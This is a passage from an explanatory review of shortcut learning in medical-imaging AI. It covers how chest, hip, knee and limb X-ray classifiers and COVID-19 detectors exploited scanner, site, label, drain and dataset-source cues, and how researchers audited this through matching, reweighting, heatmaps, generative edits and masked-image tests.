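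*Mask of Truth* (2025) takes a more systematic approach, covering different parts of medical images and comparing the resulting AUCs. For chest X-rays, this gave strong evidence that networks can rely on parts of the image irrelevant to the disease. For retinal photographs used to detect glaucoma, the AUCs showed no sign of a shortcut. According to the paper, a heatmap may not show whether the network uses one there either.

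### Why the portable cue can survive a move to another hospital

A network can use signs of a portable machine in the same way as hospital A's letter in the earlier example. Imagine a single hospital where 40 of 100 X-rays taken at the bedside with a portable machine show pneumonia, compared with 10 of 100 taken in the X-ray department. A network that only detects whether an X-ray was taken at the bedside would have an AUC of 0.70, the same as the letter rule.

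Unlike the letter, this cue also separates patients at other hospitals. If a second hospital has similar figures, its AUC is also 0.70 and the generalization gap is zero. But the network would be useless in an intensive care unit, where every X-ray is portable and all the scores tie. It would also give a low score to anyone with pneumonia who walked in. Zech and colleagues warn in their journal paper that models which exploit common medical practice may generalize well and still have limited clinical use.

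How well a network can still recognise portable X-rays at another hospital depends on which features it learned. The other hospital's machines may print the word PORTABLE in a different place or not at all, but the AP projection and the posture of a patient in bed are much the same everywhere. A network that had learned all three would lose only the lettering, so an external test would reveal only part of its reliance on portable machines.

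Yayan recommends reporting results separately for AP and PA images. This would be more informative because a network can't use the projection to rank patients within either group. Splitting the results by portable and fixed machines would be even better, but nobody outside the hospital has the records needed to do this for the NIH images.

### Two departments with different machines

Even when every X-ray is portable, the images may contain subtler cues to the department they came from. Zech and colleagues took portable X-rays from Mount Sinai whose records named the department, 28,841 from inpatient wards and 2,235 from the emergency department, and trained a network to tell the two groups apart. It correctly classified all 5,805 ward images and all 449 emergency images in the test set. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

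The team later worked out the reason. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted greys, so air looked white, and these images carried distinctive text giving the side of the body and the use of a portable scanner. Anyone who put a Fujifilm image beside a Konica Minolta one could have seen the difference, but the researchers write that they noticed these features only when they reviewed the images by hand. They don't credit a heatmap or another hospital's data with the discovery.

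The department is a weak shortcut for predicting pneumonia, even when a network recognizes it perfectly. By the formula above, ranking every ward patient above every emergency patient would give an AUC of only about 0.51 on these test images, because the two pneumonia rates are fairly close and 93% of the images come from the wards. With equal numbers from each department, the AUC would be 0.54, still far below the 0.861 that the hospital's name gave on the mixture of Mount Sinai and NIH images. The paper's summary says that networks detected both hospital and department and adjusted their predictions accordingly, but the experiments supporting the claim about adjusted predictions concern hospitals.

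### Hip fractures in matched patients

Some of the same researchers later studied how much of a classifier's performance such cues could explain. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's health system for *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). According to the clinical notes, 3% of the X-rays had a fracture. The researchers used a network pretrained on everyday photographs to turn each image into a list of numbers, from which they predicted fracture, 5 patient traits and 14 features of the hospital process, such as the scanner, the technician and the priority of the order.

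All 20 predictions were better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for the manufacturer, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture. Predicting the scanner variables was relatively easy because the researchers kept only the two most common values of each. A model that used the hospital-process variables and no image predicted fracture better than the images did, with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the images did not improve it.

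These results show that the cues were available and predicted fracture. To test whether the classifier depended on them, Badgeley and colleagues changed which patients were in the test set without altering the images. They matched each of the 207 test images with a fracture to the most similar image without one. They measured similarity by Gower's method, which scales the difference on each variable to between 0 and 1 and averages the results. If fractures were concentrated on one scanner, the matched images without fractures would mostly come from that scanner too, so the scanner would no longer separate the groups. The researchers repeated the matching with progressively more variables.

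| How the researchers chose the healthy images | AUC for fracture |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched also on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched also on hospital-process variables | 0.52 |

The 95% confidence interval of the last figure runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so the classifier was no better than guessing once the scanner and the other variables stopped predicting fracture. The effects of symptoms and scanners are hard to separate here because matching on symptoms also happened to even out the odds of fracture on the two most common scanners, perhaps because staff send different kinds of patient to different machines. Studies of this kind more often match on age and sex alone, which would have left the problem almost undetectable.

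Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the classifier predicted fracture indirectly, through these variables. Their design made this likely. They shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, did not retrain the network's filters on hip images, and then reduced its output to ten numbers per image. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those numbers. A thin fracture line probably left little trace in them, and the training set had only 572 images with a fracture. The study therefore shows that a classifier can reach an AUC of 0.78 while detecting little or nothing of the disease, though it doesn't show that fracture detectors usually work this way.

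The researchers found a counterexample when they repeated the matching on the test results of a hip-fracture network that William Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide. Its AUC stayed at 0.99. That network had about twice as many training images, and the fracture rate in its data was 12%. A separate network first located the hip joint and cropped the image to it, which removed most of the places where markers appear and left the joint at 1024 by 1024 pixels. The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less strict, but an AUC of 0.99 after matching makes it unlikely that the network relied much on the variables that were available.

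A classifier that draws on a patient's history can mislead a doctor who already knows that history. Suppose a recent fall triples the odds of a fracture, and the network's score triples them again only because it has detected signs of the fall. A doctor who treats the two as independent will multiply the odds by nine instead of three. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a naive Bayes model, which combines pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Combining the image score with the patient's traits in this way gave an AUC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. With the hospital-process variables included, the figures were 0.90 and 0.91. These losses are small, but AUC would not reflect most of the harm from odds that are three times too high.

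### Whether matching is a fair test

A drop in performance after matching doesn't prove that a network used a shortcut, because matching may also make the task harder. Healthy people who resemble fracture patients in every recorded respect may have hips that are more difficult to read. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) faced the same problem in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, which applied a similar idea to chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They used notes from each patient's earlier hospital stays to estimate the probability of each finding before the X-ray was taken. They then paired ill and healthy patients with nearly equal probabilities, so that guessing a patient's history from the image would not help a network, and performance fell substantially.

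They also tried a gentler correction that keeps every patient but changes how much each one counts. A patient with diagnosis y and history c gets the weight

w = P(y) / P(y | c)

Suppose 10% of all patients have a finding, but one patient's notes suggest a probability of 60%. That patient gets a weight of 0.10/0.60 = 0.17 if the finding is present and 0.90/0.40 = 2.25 if it is absent. Surprising cases therefore count for more, which makes history and diagnosis unrelated in the weighted data. Performance fell with weighting too, but by less than with pairing. One likely reason is that pairing discards most of the healthy patients with an uneventful history, who are presumably the easiest to identify as healthy, while weighting keeps them.

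Wang and colleagues found that networks generally did worse among patients with a high prior probability, and could not rule out that these cases are simply harder. The hip fracture cases may also have been harder, but they would have to be very hard to bring a working fracture detector down to 0.52, and the Adelaide network performed well on its matched patients.

### Beer, refried beans and knee X-rays

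This ambiguity disappears if the label has no visible sign. In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a person avoided beer or refried beans. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they used more than 25,000 images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of knee disease. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The AUC for beans is close to what projection alone would give for consolidation in the NIH images.

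The images came from several clinical centres. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, identified the centre from a knee X-ray with over 95% accuracy, and found that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between centres. Eating habits may well differ too. If 60% of people avoided beer at one centre and 30% at another of the same size, predicting beer avoidance from the centre alone would give an AUC of 0.65. To reach 0.73, the networks probably combined the centre with other cues. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an article from the researchers' own institution, mentions differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. Hill adds that a network could even learn the year of the X-ray. Attempts to remove such cues helped only marginally, because the networks then used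 others that they had not used before.

The researchers also made heatmaps, and Dartmouth Health illustrates its article with one for refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) calls these maps spurious. Knees contain no sign of beans, so a bright region can at most mark where the network found a substitute. If the label had been a plausible disease, readers could easily have mistaken a bright patch on the joint for a discovery.

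### Scanner and site in current models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a network already trained on a large collection of images, instead of training a whole network for each diagnosis. They then fit a small classifier to the model's embedding of each X-ray, which is the list of numbers the model produces for that image. Badgeley and colleagues used a similar method with a network trained on photographs, so it matters whether embeddings from newer models also contain information about the scanner.

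Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, tested 18 public models on chest X-rays from ReXGradient-160K, a collection from 79 sites that records the scanner's manufacturer. A linear classifier fitted to the embeddings identified the manufacturer, out of 15, with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common one. For the institution, out of 37, the accuracy was 46.6%, compared with 20.3% for always guessing the most common one.

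The figure for institutions is well below the near-perfect scores for naming public collections. This may be partly because each public collection was compressed and resized in its own way, whereas ReXGradient's institutions share a single release. The comparison is loose, because choosing among 37 options is harder than choosing among four, and nobody retrained the foundation models for the task. The difference between portable and fixed machines is unlikely to explain the near-perfect scores, since *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* describes a study restricted to PA images, which staff seldom take at the bedside. Much of the signal also remains at low resolution. When Dack and Dai shrank their cropped images to 32 by 32 pixels, their network still reached an F1 score of 93.67%.

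Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also compared the models with one another by counting how many of each X-ray's nearest neighbours (the images with the most similar embeddings) two models shared. Considered alone, the collection an X-ray came from explained 48% of the variation in this agreement, and the projection explained 36%. The 14 disease findings explained 10%. The scanner's brand seems to matter less here, since no pair of models agreed significantly more or less within one manufacturer's images than across manufacturers.

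A disease classifier built on these embeddings could use the manufacturer, but none of this proves that it does. Badgeley and colleagues complained in 2019 that the largest public collections lacked the records needed for matching. ReXGradient records at least the manufacturer, so researchers could now choose ill and healthy patients scanned on the same make of machine and measure how much of a classifier's AUC remains.

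## Technologists' initials on limb X-rays and drains on chest X-rays

Technologists who take X-rays often mark them with their initials and a letter showing which side of the body is pictured. In a study in the American Journal of Roentgenology, Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and colleagues examined how such labels affect a network that sorts upper-limb X-rays into normal and abnormal. They used MURA, a public collection of 40,561 X-rays from Stanford. According to Physics World, the team trained one DenseNet-121 on the original images, a second on images with a black box over each label, and a third on the labels alone. A radiologist then inspected heatmaps of 500 test images for each network.

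| What the network saw | AUC | What the heatmaps emphasised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images | 0.844 | Labels, in 89% of images |
| Images with the labels covered | 0.857 | Bones and other anatomy, in 91% of images |
| Labels alone | 0.638 | |

Covering the labels changed the heatmaps almost completely but raised the AUC by only 0.013. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels* (2021) gives a p-value of 0.02 for that gain, so it is probably not due to which images were in the test set. But training the same network twice can also shift the AUC a little, and comparing just two networks doesn't rule that out.

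The rise in AUC is also odd, because covering the labels removes usable information. They predict abnormality in the test images much as they do in the training images. Perhaps the first network had used them badly, for instance by memorising initials that happened to appear on abnormal training images.

The heatmaps seem to have overstated how much the first network depended on the labels. If the labels alone give an AUC of about 0.64, most of the network's performance (an AUC of 0.844) must have come from elsewhere in the image, presumably the bones. As with the bright edges in Zech's heatmaps, the labels may have raised the scores of normal and abnormal images alike. Testing the first network on images with the labels covered would have measured its reliance on them directly, which comparing separately trained networks does not. Since all the images came from Stanford, the AUCs can't show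 how well the network would perform on X-rays marked with the initials of another hospital's staff.

The team could not determine which aspect of the labels predicted abnormality. One possibility is that the labels partly indicated the body part. In *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner (2021) reports that the share of abnormal studies in MURA ranges from 27% for hands to 52% for shoulders. Ranking studies by body part alone would give an AUC of about 0.59. If some technologists mostly X-ray shoulders, their initials would partly indicate the body part and so help predict abnormality.

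The heatmaps may not have raised the suspicion about the labels, either. According to Physics World, the team started from the hypothesis that covering labels would direct the network towards the anatomy. A heatmap over the bones, like one over the lungs, also doesn't establish what the second network had learned. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* gives the same caution about its own Grad-CAM maps of similar X-rays.

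### Drains in the NIH images

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a plastic tube that lets the air out. The drain can be a shortcut even though it comes from the treatment rather than the imaging, and so is not an artifact as defined here.

Oakden-Rayner noticed the drains while looking through the NIH images, and had written about them online by December 2017. The later paper, *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), reviews around 700 images from each of the NIH and MURA collections. About 80% of the NIH images labelled as pneumothorax showed a chest drain, often with no other sign of the condition, probably because the treatment had worked. Oakden-Rayner asked what a model could learn from such labels "other than the appearance of chest tubes".

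A few months later, Baltruschat, Nickisch and colleagues (2018) used Grad-CAM heatmaps to check whether their own network was relying on the drain. Their paper, *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification*, cited the online post and included maps of two test images. The brightest area was over the pneumothorax in one image and over the drain in the other. They wrote that this proved Oakden-Rayner's concerns. Two images are too few to prove them, but the second is a good illustration.

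*Network output visualization to uncover limitations of deep learning detection of pneumothorax* (Crosby, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 67% of the cases its network correctly identified, the influential regions of the Grad-CAM map did not overlap with the pneumothorax. The paper also notes that the fine line at the edge of a collapsed lung is typically invisible in an X-ray shrunk to 224 or 256 pixels across. The maps are a reason to suspect a shortcut, but the lack of overlap doesn't show that the drain was the cause. The network, a VGG19, also lacks the simple final layers that make such maps exact.

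### Performance with and without a drain

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured the effect without heatmaps in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Hidden stratification is their name for unrecognised subgroups within a label on which a model does much better or worse than its overall score suggests. Oakden-Rayner looked through the mistakes of a copy of CheXNet that John Zech had made public, found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain, and then recorded whether each pneumothorax image in the test set showed one. The model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain, 0.77 for cases without, and 0.87 overall.

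(The three figures don't quite fit together. If the healthy images are the same throughout, the overall AUC is the average of the other two, weighted by the share of cases with a drain. With the 80% that the paper reports, it would be 0.91.)

Part of the difference may come from the labels. In the dataset review, only 60% of the NIH pneumothorax labels on images without a drain were correct. If the other 40% are in effect healthy patients, each would outrank a healthy patient half the time, so even a perfect detector would score only 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 on this subgroup. That figure is uncertain because the 60% comes from a small sample and the mislabelled patients may look more suspicious than healthy ones. But if the highest possible score may be about 0.80, a score of 0.77 is weak evidence that the network depended on drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list poor labels as one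 cause of hidden stratification.

Stronger evidence came from Munich in 2020, where radiologists annotated each image for the size of the pneumothorax and the presence of a tube. In *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*, Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues tested CheXNet and a second network on 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, 1,652 of them with a pneumothorax. CheXNet's AUC for a pneumothorax on one side was 0.765. It reached 0.875 when large pneumothoraces with a tube were compared with healthy lungs without one. Neither network could distinguish cases without a tube from controls with one.

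Neither wrong labels nor small pneumothoraces alone can explain that result, because swapping in controls with a tube doesn't change the cases. Controls with a tube may also differ from those without one in other ways, for instance because they recently had chest surgery. Erasing the tube from an image and scoring it again would rule out those differences as the explanation.

### Why a drain misleads at every hospital

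Like the signs of a portable machine, drains can help a network at any hospital, because they are the usual treatment everywhere. In a follow-up on 3,062 of the Munich X-rays, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, counted a tube in 74.9% of the patients with a pneumothorax on one side and in 12.7% of the controls. By the earlier formula for a yes-or-no feature, ranking patients by the tube alone would give

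AUC = ½ + ½ × (0.749 − 0.127) = 0.81

CheXNet, which had learned from NIH images, scored 0.778 on these patients. Someone who looked only for tubes would have done slightly better.

The external test on the Munich images couldn't reveal reliance on the drain, because the share of treated patients is about as high there as in the NIH images. Doctors insert a drain only after they have found the pneumothorax, so the tube rule, which finds three quarters of the Munich cases, would miss every undiagnosed case. Undiagnosed patients are the ones for whom a detector would be useful.

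The Munich team wanted a network to move urgent X-rays to the front of the queue. X-rays with a pneumothorax waited an average of an hour and a half for a radiologist's report, almost as long as those without one. A network that ranks X-rays by whether they show a drain would prioritize patients whose doctors have already treated them.

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues tried to make the network detect the pneumothorax itself by training it on images in which people had outlined the displaced edge of the lung. Their Algorithm 1 had outlines for about half of its positive training images, and Algorithm 2 had them for all.

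| Network | Overall AUC | Cases with a tube | Cases without a tube |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm 1 | 0.726 | 0.767 | 0.601 |
| Algorithm 2 | 0.877 | 0.892 | 0.831 |

The difference between the subgroups shrank from 0.166 to 0.061 and was no longer significant for a pneumothorax wider than a centimetre. The outlines probably account for much of this improvement, but Algorithm 2 also learned from more hospitals, and about 3% of its training images came from the Munich hospital itself. A cruder remedy is to exclude every image with a drain. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* did this and still reports AUCs above 0.94, so a network can detect a pneumothorax without relying on a drain.

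### Finding a subgroup that nobody recorded

Splitting the results by drain is simple once someone thinks to check for drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find the subgroups that matter. Experts can list and label them in advance, which is laborious and misses any subgroup they don't think of. Someone can look through the model's errors for a pattern, as Oakden-Rayner did. Or a program can cluster the images by the network's internal features and pick out the clusters with many errors.

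They tried the third approach on the NIH pneumothorax cases. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would have had a good chance of spotting the difference. The method helped little on MURA, because implanted metal, such as joint replacements, was about equally common in both clusters, even though a network detected it far more easily (AUC 0.98) than degenerative joint disease (0.76).

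The MURA result also shows why a gap between subgroups does not prove that a network uses a shortcut. Implanted metal counts as abnormal in that collection, so responding to it is correct. Similarly, the Adelaide hip-fracture network had a sensitivity of 98% overall but 90% for subtle fractures, most likely because they are hard to see.

Hospitals record age and sex, and audits commonly split results by them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that such audits miss anything the records leave out. They can also point to the wrong cause of a difference in performance. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), a pneumothorax classifier performed differently for men and women in CheXpert, where drains are more common in one sex than the other. After the researchers balanced the data by drain, the difference was no longer significant.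 This suggests that drains accounted for a good part of the apparent sex difference, though it doesn't prove that the difference had vanished.

### Answer cues in medical exam questions

Researchers test multimodal models, which take text as well as images, on question sets that contain similar cues. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited six sets containing 7,706 multiple-choice questions with medical images. They looked for anything that could give away the answer without the intended reading of the image, and used the language model GPT-5.4 for much of the screening. The screens flagged 4,970 of the 13,940 images for arrows, circles or other added marks, and 955 for devices or materials from treatment, such as tubes and implants.

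To test whether models use the added marks, the MedQA-MM team edited the images in 200 questions. They erased the mark, pasted the repaired patch back into the image and ran both versions ten times through each model. Human reviewers judged 45 of 46 sampled edits valid. Three of the more affected models lost between 3.2 and 3.75 percentage points of accuracy, or about seven questions in 200. Other models' reasoning often mentioned the marks, but their accuracy fell little without them, so the reasoning was a poor guide to whether a model depended on the marks.

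The text revealed the answers far more than the images did. A panel of open models answered 63% of the questions correctly with both the text and the image, and 54% without the image. Evening out the lengths of the answer options, for instance by shortening a correct answer that was conspicuously longer than the others, lowered models' scores by 6.6 points on average.

Drains and other devices were a minor problem. The audit confirmed 9 of 1,347 candidates as shortcuts and classed 48 as borderline. In many exam questions, the tube is part of what the examinee should notice, and question writers pick images one at a time, whereas a hospital archive shows whatever treatment its patients had. The team did not test how much the nine mattered, because erasing a tube or an implant can change the medical content of the image. They chose instead to drop such questions from their cleaned-up set.

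## COVID-19 detectors that recognised where the images came from

In the X-ray datasets that researchers assembled in early 2020 to train COVID-19 detectors, the shortcut and the disease coincided almost completely, whereas in the hospital data described so far they only tended to occur together. Few hospitals had released images of the new disease, so many teams took their COVID-positive X-rays from a public GitHub collection started by Joseph Paul Cohen and colleagues, to which doctors around the world contributed. They took their COVID-negative X-rays from older collections, often the NIH images, which date from 1992 to 2015. The negative labels were very reliable because nobody in those older images could have had COVID-19, but a classifier could also infer the diagnosis from any feature that revealed which collection an image came from.

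If every ill patient comes from one collection and every healthy patient from another, the collection's name alone predicts illness with an AUC of ½ + ½ × (1 − 0) = 1, by the earlier formula for a yes-or-no feature. In the 2018 pneumonia study, the hospital's name alone had an AUC of 0.861.

*A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes an early detector by Narin and colleagues with a reported accuracy of 98%. Its data were 50 COVID-19 images from the GitHub collection and 50 healthy images from a collection of children's X-rays, so a network could do very well by distinguishing adults from children.

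The usual remedies don't work on such data, because balancing and the weighting that Wang, Zhang and Oberst used both need ill and healthy patients from each source, and no NIH patient has COVID-19. Joseph Janizek of the University of Washington calls this worst-case confounding in an account by the university's Allen School of computer science.

### The heatmaps of COVID-Net

Some of the first papers on COVID-19 detectors included heatmaps to reassure readers that the network relied on the lungs. *COVID-Net* (Wang, Lin and Wong, 2020) did so for one of the first open-source detectors. They trained it on COVIDx, a dataset they merged from five public collections. COVIDx had 358 COVID-19 images from 266 patients, plus images from 8,066 patients without pneumonia and 5,538 with pneumonia from other causes. All the images from patients without pneumonia, and many from patients with other kinds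 of pneumonia, came from a competition dataset built from the NIH images. None of the COVID-19 images came from that dataset.

COVID-Net classified 93.3% of the test images correctly and found 91% of the COVID-19 cases. Wang and colleagues then checked it with GSInquire, which marks the image regions it identifies as critical to a decision. Their paper shows X-rays of several COVID-19 patients with these regions in red, mostly inside the lungs. From this they concluded that the network "was not relying on improper information to make decisions", and gave markup symbols and imaging artifacts as examples. They added that without such an audit it is very difficult to notice when a network is right for the wrong reason.

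The pictures can't support that conclusion. They show a few COVID-positive patients and no negative ones, but a network could recognise the NIH images from features that only the negative images have. Differences in sharpness or contrast between two collections, like a scanner's grain, also appear inside the lungs.

### Half of the performance

The most thorough audit of such detectors is *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021). They suspected a shortcut before they made any heatmaps. According to the Allen School, they reasoned that the scarcity of COVID-19 images, and the way researchers had made up for it, would lead networks to learn where the images came from.

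They built two datasets. One followed the common practice of taking COVID-19 cases from the GitHub collection and negatives from the NIH. In the other, both groups came from the Valencia region of Spain, with COVID-19 cases from a collection called BIMCV and negatives from PadChest. Networks trained on each dataset had an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset. When tested on the other dataset, their AUC was 0.70 in one direction and 0.76 in the other.

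The Allen School's account says that accuracy fell by half. Taken literally, half of an AUC of 0.99 would be 0.495, which is guessing. The statement makes sense if one counts only the part of the AUC above 0.5:

(0.76 − 0.5) / (0.99 − 0.5) = 0.53

(0.70 − 0.5) / (0.99 − 0.5) = 0.41

So the networks kept about half of their advantage over guessing. An internal AUC of 0.99 means that the network ranked a healthy person above an ill one in 1% of pairs, compared with 24 to 30% at the other site.

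A gap of this size could have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked several. Simple overfitting can't explain it, because the networks did almost perfectly on new images from the same dataset. The networks' architecture also made little difference. The team told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that published papers gave directions for making a model but didn't include the trained model, and that the same directions can produce different networks because training involves chance. They therefore started from a representative design, varied it, and audited hundreds of networks.

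The networks trained on the Spanish data also lost performance, although those images came from a single region, so the varied origins of the GitHub images cannot fully explain the problem. Using one region did not help because the ill and the healthy patients still came from different collections within it.

Differences in disease severity are harder to rule out. If the Spanish COVID-19 patients had milder disease, a network trained on the GitHub dataset would do worse on them for medical reasons. This could explain part of that network's drop in performance, but not why the Spanish networks also did worse on the GitHub patients, who should then have been easier to classify.

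### What the expected-gradients maps showed

To find out which shortcuts the networks had learned, DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps with expected gradients, a method from the same laboratory. The value for pixel i of an image x is

φᵢ(x) = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ]

Here f is the network's score, x′ is a reference image drawn at random from a set of X-rays, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The software blends the reference with the image being explained in the proportion α. It then calculates the gradient of the score at the blend and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the difference between the two images. It repeats this with many references and blends, and E is the average of the results. The values for all pixels add up to the image's score minus the average score of the references.

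Expected gradients correct a weakness of the plain gradient. Suppose the score depends on the brightness m of a marker, rising as 20m until m reaches 0.5 and then staying at 10. In an X-ray with m = 1, dimming the marker slightly doesn't change the score, so the plain gradient is zero and the heatmap doesn't highlight the marker. Expected gradients compare the X-ray with a reference that has no marker, averaging the gradient over blends of the two images. The gradient is 20 for blends with α below 0.5 and zero for the rest, so the average is 10. Multiplying this by the brightness difference of 1 gives 10, the marker's full contribution to the score.

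The result depends on the choice of references. If half of them have the same marker in the same place, the difference for that half is zero, and the marker's value drops to 5. If all of them have it, the marker disappears from the map.

Some of the maps highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted laterality markers, arrows, the edges and corners of the image, or the diaphragm, with or without the lungs. Markers and arrows are easy to recognise as irrelevant, but the diaphragm is harder to judge because its height and shape depend on the patient's posture and how deeply they breathe in, but can also change with disease.

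Janizek told the Allen School that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems only became clear over many. This objection applies directly to audits like COVID-Net's, whose published pictures cover only a few patients. It also means that heatmaps are rather laborious to use, since someone has to look through many of them.

### Turning negative X-rays into positive ones

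DeGrave and colleagues compared the maps with images from a CycleGAN, a pair of generative networks that learn to translate between two groups of pictures. One generator, G, turns COVID-negative X-rays into images that resemble the positive ones, and the other, F, does the reverse. Two further networks, the discriminators, try to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generators train to deceive them. This alone would allow G to output any convincing positive X-ray, whatever the input. Training therefore also penalises the difference between an image and its translation there and back:

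L_cycle = E‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

where x is a negative image, y a positive one, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences over all pixels. The penalty encourages G to keep the patient's anatomy and change mainly what distinguishes the two groups.

The generators altered many of the features that the heatmaps had highlighted, such as the markers and the image borders. The CycleGAN does not use the classifiers, so an error in the heatmap method does not explain this agreement. But for the same reason, the generated images alone only show how the two collections differ. The researchers therefore ran these images through the classifiers they were auditing, which typically assigned them to the opposite class from the originals. DeGrave told Physics World that this meant the features the generators had changed were the ones the classifiers used.

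That is true of at least some of them. A generator changes the letters, the edges, the contrast and perhaps the lungs all at once, and can also make changes too faint for a person to see. Any of these may have done most of the work. (The same group later used generated images to audit skin cancer classifiers.)

### Swapping the markers

The researchers then edited individual features by hand. They swapped the written markers within pairs of COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays. They also moved the shoulders in an image, because shoulder position differed between the two groups. As a control, they used 1,000 random patches to measure how much pasting alone changed the score. They concluded from these edits that the networks depended on the markers.

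The paper gives the scores as log odds. A log odds of L corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−L), so zero means 50%. These are the scores of two X-rays before and after editing:

| Original answer | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-positive | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| COVID-negative | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |

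In the first case the odds fell by a factor of about 280, but the network remained almost certain that the patient had COVID-19, so the other features it used were enough for the diagnosis. In the second case the odds rose about a millionfold, from one in a million to roughly even. With a threshold of 50%, the image would still narrowly count as negative. A hospital screening for an infectious disease would probably choose a lower threshold, and the edit would then change the diagnosis.

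This is better evidence than anything in the pneumonia study that a network used a particular visible feature, because only that feature changed. However, it only shows the effect on individual examples. Measuring how much the markers contributed to the AUC of 0.99 would require swapping them throughout the test set and recalculating the AUC.

### Shortcuts that an external test would miss

DeGrave and colleagues also argue that a good result at another hospital would not prove that a detector relies on signs of the disease. They trained networks to predict an X-ray's projection and the patient's sex, and these networks did well on both internal test data and the other dataset. Either cue could therefore raise a COVID-19 detector's external AUC, just as signs of a portable X-ray machine can raise a pneumonia detector's.

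Projection could contribute a good deal to performance. Suppose 80% of COVID-19 patients have an AP image because they are too ill to stand, compared with 30% of the others. Ranking by projection alone then gives an AUC of ½ + ½ × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.75, about as much as the audited networks achieved externally. So one can't assume that the half of their performance that survived external testing came from medical features. Sex could contribute much less. If 60% of the COVID-19 patients and 50% of the others are men, ranking by sex alone gives an AUC of only 0.55, even if the network identifies sex perfectly.

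These results do not show that the COVID-19 detectors used projection or sex. Sex is easy to read from a chest X-ray, but the score of the pneumonia classifier in the 2020 adversarial study did not reveal it, so that classifier evidently made little use of sex as a cue. The argument of DeGrave and colleagues requires only that a detector could use such a cue without an external test revealing it, and their experiment is enough to show that. Splitting the results by projection, as Yayan recommends, would help show whether a particular detector uses it. The shoulder edits come closer to showing such use than the prediction experiment does, because they tested how the classifier itself responded when a sign of the patient's position changed.

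### X-rays without lungs

A much simpler demonstration had appeared in April 2020, more than a year before the audit was published in Nature Machine Intelligence. Maguolo and Nanni took X-rays from the GitHub collection, the NIH, CheXpert and the collection of children's X-rays. They shrank each image until its shorter side measured 360 pixels, then covered the centre with a black square at most 300 pixels across. On a square image, the largest square covers 69% of the area and leaves a frame 30 pixels wide. They then trained AlexNet, a small and by then rather old network, to identify which collection each image came from.

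With the largest black square, the AUC for distinguishing the COVID-19 images from the NIH images was 0.928. It was 0.987 against CheXpert and 0.993 against the images of children. The three older collections were even easier to tell apart from one another, with an AUC of 0.999 for each pair. The researchers suspected the network might be using the shape of the image or its contrast, so they cropped the images to more similar proportions and evened out the contrast. The AUCs for the COVID-19 images were still 0.921, 0.957 and 0.974.

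(The network was less impressive at naming the COVID-19 images outright. With the largest square it assigned 88 of the 144 to the right collection, and after the cropping only 59. Most of its success came from hardly ever mistaking an older image for one from the GitHub collection.)

The experiment shows that a high internal AUC on such data is no evidence that a detector uses the lungs, because a network that can't see most of the lungs also gets a high AUC. It doesn't prove that any published detector ignored the lungs. Maguolo and Nanni recommend that anyone who uses the GitHub collection also report the result of a source detector, so that readers can judge how much the lungs add. This check doesn't require data from a second hospital or a heatmap.

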